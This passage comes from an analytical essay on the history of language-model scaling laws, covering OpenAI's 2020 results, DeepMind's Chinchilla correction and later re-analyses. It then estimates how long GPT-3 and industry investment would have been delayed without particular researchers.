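| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |

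The largest published model had thus grown about elevenfold in the year after GPT-2. All four projects were under way before OpenAI published its laws, and none of the teams published a scaling law to justify the size it chose. Even without a theory, a company had reasons to take a step of this size. It could hope to set a record on a standard test, and NVIDIA also wanted to sell chips.

The T5 researchers came closest to OpenAI's question. They asked how best to use four times as much compute, and compared larger models, longer training and larger batches. All three helped, and larger models helped most. A model four times larger did about as well as one twice as large trained for twice as long. This was a fair test of how to divide a budget, but it covered only one increase in compute and produced no formula that could be applied to further increases. Meena's researchers addressed a different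 part of the argument, finding that versions of their chatbot with lower loss also got better ratings from people.

Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou co-wrote both Baidu's 2017 paper and the T5 paper, and Mostofa Patwary, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, worked on Megatron. Google and NVIDIA therefore had people who had measured power laws themselves. This fits Gwern's view that Google had the means to go further but lacked the conviction. In his essay *Scaling hypothesis*, he also describes the idea as hard to prove before somebody had done it.

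### DeepMind's correction

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited how to divide a compute budget in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

For the first, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. For the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that was too small or too large for its budget did worse, so the losses formed a valley, and they took the lowest point of a parabola fitted to it. For the third, they fitted a formula to all the results:

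*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect model. The other terms are the penalties for having too few parameters, *N*, and too few training tokens, *D*. With compute fixed at 6*ND*, making *N* 1 percent larger means making *D* about 1 percent smaller. The first penalty then falls by α percent of its value and the second rises by β percent of its value. At the best split these changes cancel, so

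α*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β*B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

Replacing *D* with *C*/(6*N*) shows that the best *N* grows as *C*<sup>β/(α+β)</sup>. If α and β are equal, parameters and data should both grow as the square root of compute.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Parameters with ten times the compute | Data with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
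| Parabolas at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | × 3.1 | × 3.2 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | × 2.9 | × 3.5 |
| OpenAI's 2020 rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | × 5.4 | × 1.9 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues had published the same sum two and a half years earlier. But they could not simply have done this calculation, because their *n* was the number of examples in a dataset, not the number of tokens processed in training, and they had not varied how long each model trained.

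Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they had read:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
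| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Their first method implied that the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. The 2020 formula implied ten times as many parameters and a tenth of the text.

They built Chinchilla to test the new rule, using about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. A group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 percent and did worse on only four.

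The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different mixture of text. With over four times as much training text, it was more likely to have seen some test questions. DeepMind had only these two large runs to compare. But the smaller experiments gave consistent results, including when repeated on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, and a model four times smaller would not normally be expected to perform better.

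DeepMind's result corrected OpenAI's work, so it can't count as an independent discovery. Hoffmann and colleagues started from the question in the 2020 paper and credited Kaplan and colleagues with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. DeepMind's work on large language models had begun when Irving arrived from OpenAI.

### Why the 2020 answer was different

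Hoffmann and colleagues blamed OpenAI's learning-rate schedule, which lowered the rate over 131 billion tokens in every run. After 10 billion tokens on that schedule, a model has a higher loss than it would on a schedule designed to end there, so OpenAI's results underestimated how well short runs could do. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that most of OpenAI's models were small, and that the trend bends slightly at larger scales.

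The learning rate turned out to be a minor cause. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Tomer Porian and colleagues made their step-by-step corrections with more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The exponent for model size, before OpenAI's batch-size correction, fell as follows:

| Setup, with each change added to the last | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
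|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to the length of the run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first error was that Kaplan and colleagues left the network's last layer out when they counted model size and compute. This layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out hardly matters for a large model but misses about 90 percent of the smallest ones. Suppose that 100 times the compute really requires a model 10 times larger, which is an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses 90 percent of the small model and 10 percent of the large one, the model seems to grow 90-fold and the compute 900-fold, which gives an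 exponent of 0.66.

The second error was the warmup, which lasted 1.57 billion tokens in every run. That was longer than the ideal training time for some of the small models, so they had to be trained on extra text to get past it. Small models therefore seemed to need more data than they did, which made the amount of data needed seem to grow slowly with compute and the number of parameters needed seem to grow quickly.

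The last change, tuning the optimizer, mainly gave small models smaller batches. OpenAI's batch-size correction seems to have already solved the same problem. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned batches but put the first two errors back, they got an exponent of 0.72, almost exactly the 0.73 that OpenAI had published.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a simpler explanation, mostly with algebra. A network's embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, grow in proportion to its width. If a network keeps the same shape as it grows, its other parameters grow as the cube of the width. The total is then

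*N*<sub>total</sub> = *N* + ω*N*<sup>1/3</sup>

where *N* leaves out the embeddings, as OpenAI's count did, and ω is a constant. For networks like DeepMind's, the two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters, well inside the range that OpenAI studied. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula, rewrote it in terms of *N*, and simulated 20 models of the sizes that OpenAI had used. The exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, with at most 4.6 million parameters, and found 0.49 with the full count and 0.74 without the embeddings.

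They also explained why OpenAI's exponent for loss against compute, 0.057 before correction, was so much lower than the 0.155 to 0.178 implied by DeepMind's formula. OpenAI's law has no constant for the loss that remains however much compute is used, so fitting it to the same points gives a flatter line.

In both accounts, miscounting was the largest single cause and the fall in learning rate mattered little. They differ on whether miscounting was enough by itself. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times more compute and measured the effect of the warmup directly, so their longer list of causes is more convincing. Either way, the errors were ordinary and happened to be largest for small models, and OpenAI then extended the resulting slope to models a hundred times larger than any it had measured.

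### Later checks on Chinchilla

DeepMind's paper also had errors. Its third method implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published figure, and fitted the formula again. They got an exponent of 0.51 for parameters instead of 0.454, and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods.

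They were suspicious partly because DeepMind had reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455, which by their estimate would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the team's fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. The paper also introduced error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

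Later work has supported the main conclusion. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again and found an exponent of about 0.50. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's stated parameter counts differ by up to 15 percent from those calculated with a standard formula, but this barely changed the results. They then deliberately introduced errors and found that adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed the exponents, while multiplying every count by the same factor did not. OpenAI made a mistake similar to the first kind when it left out the embeddings.

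The second method, the parabolas, has a less obvious weakness. The true valley is lopsided when α and β differ, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola lies slightly to one side of the true minimum. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to data from Meta's Llama 3 models. Compared with a direct fit of the formula, the method overestimated the ideal amount of data by about 60 percent. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, this error would waste about 6.5 percent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million.

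Researchers are less sure about the formula than about the equal split. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the loss with a neural network instead of DeepMind's formula, the fit improved, but the exponents were still 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for data. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with the way OpenAI's 2020 formula linked parameters and data. On one large set of training runs, this cut the error in predictions for larger models from 1.48 to 0.47, though it helped much less with the most distant predictions. Part of the 2020 formula may therefore have been better than its replacement.

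### How far apart the discoveries were

Researchers disagree about who deserves the credit. Schaeffer and colleagues name Hestness first and Kaplan "soon after", while Hoffmann and colleagues begin with Kaplan. Both choices are reasonable, because the 2020 paper combined several results, some of which others had already found. Nobody is known to have found the law for compute or the formula for dividing a budget before then.

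| Part of OpenAI's work | Closest result elsewhere | Date | Distance from OpenAI's paper | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in training data | Hestness and colleagues, Baidu | December 2017 | 25 months earlier | Partial, since Amodei had worked with some of the group |
| Network design matters less than scale | Hestness and colleagues, Baidu | December 2017 | 25 months earlier | Partial, for the same reason |
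| Critical batch size | Shallue and colleagues, Google | November 2018 | 1 month before the 2018 paper | Independent, but with no way to predict the limit |
| Power law in model size, and a joint formula with data | Rosenfeld and colleagues, mostly at MIT | September 2019 | 4 months earlier | Independent, on much smaller models |
| Comparison of ways to spend more compute | T5 researchers, Google | October 2019 | 3 months earlier | Independent, but with no formula |
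| Power law in compute | Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepMind | March 2022 | 26 months later | Built on the 2020 paper |
| Formula for dividing a compute budget | Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepMind | March 2022 | 26 months later | Written to correct the 2020 paper |

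## How long the work would have been delayed

DeepMind published its rule for dividing a compute budget 26 months after OpenAI published its own, but that gap is a poor estimate of the time that Kaplan and McCandlish saved. DeepMind's researchers started from OpenAI's 2020 paper. Without it they might have taken longer, or they might have taken less time because they would not have had its wrong answer to correct. A better estimate has to specify whose absence it assumes, which result is delayed, and who would have produced that result instead.

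### Who is missing and what comes late

In the scenario that changes history least, Kaplan and McCandlish stay in physics. Amodei still directs language-model research at OpenAI, and Henighan, Brown and the engineers who wrote the fast Transformer code still work there.

If Amodei had been absent as well, OpenAI would have lacked the manager who pushed for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kaplan probably would not have come anyway, since Amodei was the friend who persuaded him.

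The largest change removes everyone who worked at OpenAI mainly because of AI risk. Several people's motives are uncertain, so the simplest version removes Amodei's whole safety team, along with Christiano, Irving, Brown and Olah, and keeps Radford, Sutskever, Schulman and Altman.

Every case assumes that the missing people don't work on language models anywhere else. Otherwise, a rival could gain the people OpenAI lost, as DeepMind did when Irving moved there.

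Each absence could have delayed three results by different amounts: the scaling laws, GPT-3, and industry-wide investment, meaning that the largest technology companies made language models their first priority. The scaling laws came out in January 2020 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Industry-wide investment began in early 2023, after ChatGPT.

### Turning a head start into months

A result is delayed until another group is both able and willing to produce it. Deciding to build a very large language model took much longer than building one. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, reports that the project behind OPT-175B, Meta's model of GPT-3's size, took 78 days, including 33 days of training. Meta had GPT-3 to imitate and could build on Megatron-LM, free training software that NVIDIA first released in September 2019, before GPT-3 existed. A graduate student who had replicated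 GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that, with this code and enough money, a high school student could do the same.

Cottier considers access to computing power the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, followed by engineering skill. He thinks a laboratory's ability to discover the necessary ideas on its own mattered less than either.

When the missing step is a larger training run, the growth of compute gives an estimate of the wait. Suppose that the largest ordinary run uses *C*₀ operations now and that this amount grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it is *C*₀*g*<sup>*t*</sup>. If a laboratory postpones a jump by a factor of *k*, ordinary growth makes up for it when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *k*, which takes

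*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the group updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A postponed tenfold jump would therefore take ln 10 / ln 5 = 2.303 / 1.609 = 1.43 years to make up, or about 17 months. Slower growth makes the wait much longer:

| Size of the postponed jump | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
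|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10-fold | 17 months | 30 months |
| 30-fold | 25 months | 45 months |

The 2.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's figure for how fast the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. It is the better rate to use when chips are scarce, because a larger run at one laboratory then takes chips away from another. But in 2020, a company the size of Google could probably have found 10,000 chips for one model without waiting for the world's supply to grow.

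The calculation is partly circular, however, because the fivefold rate describes the years since GPT-3, when companies were already competing to match it. Chip capacity shows the same effect. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, in the surge that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. If GPT-3 helped cause this growth, compute would have grown more slowly without it, and the delay would have been longer than 17 months.

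### The value of dividing compute correctly

The same formula can convert the value of an idea into months if someone has measured that value in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured it in compute for the change from OpenAI's 2020 rule to DeepMind's. One of them was Jonathan Rosenfeld, who had proposed a joint formula for data and model size in 2019. They treated DeepMind's fitted formula for the loss as correct and calculated the loss a model would reach under the 2020 rule. They then calculated how much compute would be needed to reach the same loss with the best split between model size and data.

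At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2020 rule needed 3.7 times as much compute as the best split. Their equation gives the factor at other scales too:

| Training compute, in operations | Compute needed under the 2020 rule, relative to the best split | Equivalent growth at 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 times | 1 to 2 months |
| 10²² | 3.4 times | 9 months |
| 3.15 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 11 times | 18 months |
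| 10²⁴ | 18 times | 21 months |

The row for GPT-3 overstates what OpenAI lost, because the company had not followed its own rule exactly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the same formula, the best split between parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. That factor of three equals about eight months of growth. The result also depends on DeepMind's original constants. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the recovered data, the factor falls from 3 to about 1.7 for GPT-3, and from 11 to between 5 and 6 for a model that followed the 2020 rule.

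With either set of constants, a laboratory without the 2020 rule would have done nearly as well, and might have done better. The useful part of the 2020 paper was its forecast that loss would keep falling, which gave laboratories a reason to spend the money at all.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that, under the 2020 rule, changing from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10²² operations. If computation grows fivefold a year, that gain equals more than three and a half years of growth, compared with about ten months for the better split. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, so the physicists had no part in the larger gain. The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters and could be wrong by a large factor. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their analysis isn't causal evidence, since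 they don't know which rule most developers followed.

A laboratory could not have overlooked the better split for very long while budgets kept growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that an improvement becomes harder to miss if its benefit increases with compute. For example, suppose nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. A badly built one might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, rather than the 1,000 of a well-built one, but researchers would still notice.

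The same reasoning applies to how to split compute between model size and training text. At 10²⁰ operations the two rules perform almost equally, so a small experiment would not have shown which was better. At GPT-3's scale, anyone who tried a smaller model with more text would have seen the difference, but somebody first had to pay for runs of that size.

### Evidence from other sciences

In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers and 51 had three. He argued that multiple discovery is normal in science, and that many apparent exceptions arose because other researchers stopped work when they saw the result in print.

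Merton still thought that great scientists make a difference. The physicist Lord Kelvin reported that others had also made at least 32 of his discoveries, but it took about 30 scientists to do so. The 2020 paper is a similar case on a smaller scale, since other groups had already found several of its parts. Somebody might soon have found each part, but the combination might have taken longer. Merton's count cannot be used to estimate how much longer, because it includes only discoveries that somebody repeated.

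Pierre Azoulay and colleagues came closer to an experiment by studying early deaths, which remove scientists for reasons mostly unrelated to the state of their field. In "Superstar Extinction" (2010), they followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), Azoulay and two colleagues studied the subfields of 452 star scientists who died. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published less in those subfields. Outsiders published about 8 percent more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

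The result about outsiders, which would suggest a short delay, transfers poorly to OpenAI. A biologist could enter a dead star's subfield with an ordinary laboratory and a grant, while an outsider needed thousands of chips to train a GPT-3 in 2020. The stars had also shaped their subfields before they died, whereas Kaplan and McCandlish would never have arrived. The result about co-authors is more relevant, since it suggests that losing two leaders makes the rest of a team less productive. But it doesn't give a delay in months, because Azoulay and his colleagues measured how much scientists published, not when a particular result appeared.

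In "Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science", Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races to publish first. They used a public database where biologists deposit protein structures before publishing them, so the records show when two teams had independently finished the same project. The team that came second was only 2.5 percent less likely to publish, and its paper received about a fifth fewer citations.

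If second-place teams nearly always publish, a group that had almost finished its own scaling law for compute in January 2020 would probably have published it that year, and none did. This inference is weaker for companies than for universities, because companies can gain by keeping results secret, as OpenAI had done for six months. Still, the absence of such a paper is some evidence that no other group was within a few months of the complete result.

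### Who else would have trained a GPT-3

Cottier used three methods to estimate when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, judging from what they knew just before OpenAI announced it:

| Method | Expected date | Delay after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, assuming that a leading model uses ten times the average | July 2020 | 2 months | 50% |
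| Opinion of a researcher who had trained large language models | May 2021 | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months, and Cottier gives a 90 percent range of 5 to 17 months. Two of the three estimates fall outside that range, so the range understates how much the methods disagree. He acknowledges that it should probably be wider, since two of the estimates use the same data. The average also measures how much GPT-3 surprised people, which can happen even when several laboratories are about to do the same thing.

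Google was closer to matching GPT-3's compute than the surprise at GPT-3 suggests. By Cottier's figures, Google had used 1.1 × 10²³ operations on Meena, the chatbot it announced in January 2020, and GPT-3 used 2.9 times as many. If Google's compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached GPT-3's level about eight months later, in September 2020.

But Google had used that compute in almost the opposite way from OpenAI, training a small model on many tokens. Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, so at six operations per parameter per token it must have processed about 7 trillion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. By DeepMind's later rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have suited a model with about 30 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Meena had. Google therefore had the machines to train a model approaching GPT-3.

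The trend in model size gives a similar date. The size of the largest published model grew about elevenfold in the year after GPT-2. At that rate, models would have reached GPT-3's size of 175 billion parameters in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3. However, the trend might have started later without Amodei, because he had pushed for GPT-2, and NVIDIA based its Megatron model closely on it.

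DeepMind provides the best evidence for a short delay. Irving told Cottier that his colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push inside the company. According to its paper on Gopher, DeepMind trained the model in November and December 2020. DeepMind therefore had a model larger than GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 came out, although it did not announce the model for another year.

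DeepMind knew about GPT-3 by then. Cottier's best guess is that this knowledge sped up both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. By that estimate, without GPT-3, DeepMind would have had Gopher six months later, in the middle of 2021, about 13 months after GPT-3.

OpenAI's staff seem to have feared their lead was shorter. A senior staff member told Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out", and that the months of waiting were tense because a rival might publish first.

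Outsiders were already debating the length of the lead in August 2020. One participant in an online forum estimated it at a few years at most, arguing that companies like NVIDIA and Microsoft would keep scaling up, one paper at a time, because larger models gave better results. The participant said that NVIDIA had trained its Megatron model almost as an afterthought, and that Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test some software.

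The reply was that many companies could have profited from neural networks for years before AlexNet, but nobody tried hard enough until the hardware cost about $1,000. Gopher suggests that a handful of years was too long an estimate of the delay for a model of GPT-3's size. Meena supports the reply, since Google had the compute but didn't see what it could do with that compute.

Karen Hao thinks no other organization could have taken OpenAI's place. In a passage of *Empire of AI* that Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, she points to OpenAI's billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. She writes that the enormous costs of its models and the race that followed "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did." Ngo answers that she isn't taking Moore's law seriously enough. He presumably means that computing keeps getting cheaper, so somebody would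 eventually have built large language models anyway.

Ngo is probably right about the models, but cheaper computing is a weak reason by itself. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of a $5 million training run would take almost six years to fall to $500,000, which would have been a long wait for a university. Google did not need to wait, since it had already used a third as much compute as GPT-3 on a chatbot.

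Hao also wrote about the costs and the race, where her argument is stronger. A company that reached GPT-3's scale in small steps, to improve its existing products, might not have alarmed its competitors. So she may be partly right about the investment even if she is wrong about when the models would have appeared.

### What the safety-minded staff added

The most direct judgement on this question is an early 2023 comment under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, because the person he is answering credits him with early work on human feedback. He writes that people concerned with safety have many interesting ideas, but that these have mostly been irrelevant to AI progress. He thinks AI researchers persistently prefer clever ideas to simply paying for larger models, and that if safety-minded people have sped up AI, they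 did it almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially by training GPT-3. He adds that they did it on purpose, expecting a big advance in what AI could do.

The same discussion contains rough figures, apparently also his. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effects, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1 percent. Adding a tenth more researchers to ordinary AI work might speed it up by only 3 percent, because many of them would duplicate one another's work and because compute matters so much. Over the three years from 2018 to 2020, a 3 percent gain is about one month. The number of safety-minded staff therefore can't explain a delay of a year or more. Their absence would have caused a delay that long only if the field had stayed reluctant to pay for scale for another year.

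Christiano saw the decisions from inside OpenAI. But he was answering someone who had called his work on RLHF a prime example of safety work that sped up AI, and blaming GPT-3 made his own contribution look smaller.

He seems to have defended RLHF again in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The commenter thinks someone else would probably have used the method, because Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have found RLHF or something equally good. This argument is convincing if GPT-3 already exists. But the commenter also says that Schulman turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Without the safety staff, GPT-3 would have come later, and Schulman might have turned to language models later too.

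Altman said in the interview that outside developers had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before OpenAI released its own chatbot. He had expected one of them to build a similar product, but nobody did. A reader objected that for a long time OpenAI had banned most interesting uses of chatbots. In either case, the wave of investment in 2023 depended on a decision to release a product as well as on the date of GPT-3.

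### A range for each absence

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence. The column for the laws covers only the law for compute and the rule for dividing a budget, because other groups had already published power laws for data and model size.

| Who is missing | Delay to the published laws | Delay to a model of GPT-3's scale | Delay to industry-wide investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and McCandlish | 6 to 18 months | 0 to 6 months | 0 to 6 months |
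| Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei | 12 to 30 months | 6 to 18 months | 3 to 18 months |
| All safety-motivated staff at OpenAI | 15 to 36 months | 9 to 30 months | 6 to 30 months |

Without Kaplan and McCandlish, Amodei would still have had the code and the machines, and he would still have strongly wanted to measure how models improve. Some of his colleagues had come from Baidu, where researchers had already fitted curves to such improvement. They might have produced a rough law for compute within six months, though perhaps without the batch-size correction or the calculation of the best split. GPT-3 would have been delayed less, because OpenAI was already raising money for larger runs and GPT-2 had convinced Amodei to continue.

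This estimate depends most on the assumption that OpenAI's leaders would have paid for a hundredfold increase in parameters without a fitted curve to justify it. If they had insisted on a tenfold increase first, GPT-3 might have come as much as a year later.

Without Amodei, Radford and Sutskever would probably have continued the GPT series in smaller steps. The estimated delay is about 4 months based on Google's compute, 8 based on the trend in model size, 11 based on Cottier's average and 13 based on the adjusted date for Gopher. The range in the table extends further because all four estimates use trends or projects that OpenAI had already influenced. The T5 team and DeepMind were the most likely to have found the scaling laws instead, and growing budgets would have pushed both to ask how to divide compute.

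This estimate depends most on whether Sutskever, who also believed in scaling, could have secured the same machines and engineers for it. If he could have, the delay to GPT-3 would shrink to a few months. If the project needed someone as insistent as Amodei, the upper end of the range is more likely.

The estimated delay to investment has a wider range than the delay to GPT-3 because 30 months passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The model behind ChatGPT was already available for about ten of those months, so delaying GPT-3 would not necessarily have delayed ChatGPT by the same amount. But companies might have had less reason to hurry if models had reached GPT-3's scale more gradually.

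Without any of the safety-motivated staff, DeepMind would also have lacked Irving, who started its work on Gopher. That work is the best evidence that others would soon have done the same research. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA would still have been scaling up one model at a time, and OpenAI would have lacked many of the people who built GPT-3.

This estimate depends most on who counts as "safety-motivated." OpenAI's founders presented the company as an attempt to make advanced AI safe, and Sutskever helped lead a safety team there in 2023. If he and the other founders count, removing safety-motivated people would also remove OpenAI and GPT-1, and a delay of several years would become plausible. Counting only people who had argued publicly about AI risk before 2018 would leave Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan available but remove Amodei, who had built the team they joined.

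## Whether an early delay would have lasted

If GPT-3 had come two years late, today's models might also be two years behind, or they might have caught up by now. Some of the progress AI depended on, such as cheaper chips, would have continued without GPT-3. But much of the money that later went into chips, and some of the research, came because GPT-3 and ChatGPT had succeeded.

### Catching up or staying behind

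AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when a laboratory pauses scaling and then resumes. In one, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and the laboratory jumps back up to it afterward. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so everything after the pause is delayed by the length of the pause. The essay is about legal limits on training runs, but the models also apply to a late start.

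Both models in the table start from the same two-year postponement. The table gives the size of the largest training run in multiples of GPT-3's compute. Without a delay, compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the years since 2020. The other growth rates are invented.

| Year | No delay | Hardware is the limit | Ideas and investment are the limit | The same, with weaker investment |
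|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 5 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 2024 | 625 | 625 | 25 | 16 |
| 2025 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 125 | 64 |
| 2026 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 625 | 256 |
| Delay remaining in 2026 | None | None | 2 years | About 2½ years |

If hardware is the limit, chips keep getting better and more plentiful during the delay, while nobody uses them for large language models. Once laboratories start, they can scale up 25-fold a year until they have used up the surplus. They catch up by 2024, fitting four years of growth into two. If ideas and investment are the limit, no surplus has built up, and laboratories stay two years behind.

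In the last column, compute grows only fourfold a year after the late start, perhaps because investors are less excited, so the delay grows. It wouldn't grow merely because progress builds on itself. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that a small early push up an exponential curve could bring catastrophe significantly closer. A commenter pointed out that exponential curves have no memory. If a laboratory moves one forward by a year, every later milestone comes exactly one year sooner. By the same reasoning, a two-year delay stays two years unless the growth rate also changes.

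AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models, and gives several reasons to doubt a full catch-up. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, help with research, and generate usage data. Laboratories also learn from each run, so a laboratory that had used 10²⁷ operations in a run a year earlier would do better with 10²⁸. AI Impacts calls the usual claim that slowing AI would cause faster progress later "far too strong".

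Catching up is also harder after a late start than after a legal limit is lifted, because laboratories under a limit already know what they would build if allowed. In a world without GPT-3, somebody would first have to find out that a model of that size was worth building.

### Christiano's argument about overhangs

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as cheap computing power, that lets progress jump once someone uses it. Christiano used the idea to defend his work on RLHF in a retrospective quoted in *What just happened?*. He argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they realized their mistake. Similarly, he argued that if someone slows scaling, spending starts from a lower level and later rises faster. He would much rather that the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train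 than $1 billion, since a cheap run leaves more room for a sudden jump.

In a reply to Conjecture, he roughly estimated that making AI look a year more advanced might bring later milestones forward by only half a year, because making chips, training new researchers and building products also take time. He also thought that a year close to dangerous AI might be worth two earlier ones, since more people would be working on safety and could study models that showed the problems. By those estimates, the year lost now and the half-year gained later would cancel out.

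As an example, Christiano guessed that if researchers had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world might have reached the AI abilities of early 2023 in about 2018. A ten-year head start would have shrunk to five years. He thought building it that early would probably have been good for the world, but that faster progress had become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. So he was arguing that speeding up AI does less harm than it seems to, not recommending it.

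If the same ratio applies to delays, a two-year postponement of GPT-3 would leave today's models one year behind. But the ratio is a guess, and Christiano had a personal interest in showing that his work had done little harm.

Conjecture objected that using up an overhang itself advances AI. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before laboratories adopted it, and this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay in spreading the idea had almost no effect.

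### Habryka's estimate of ChatGPT's effect

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Christiano was badly underestimating the effect on investment. In early 2023 he argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

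Christiano answered that ChatGPT had closed a gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do. He argued that something else, probably the release of GPT-4, would soon have closed it, so ChatGPT mostly made the investment happen sooner. He also complained that if Habryka counted every important decision this way, the effects would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

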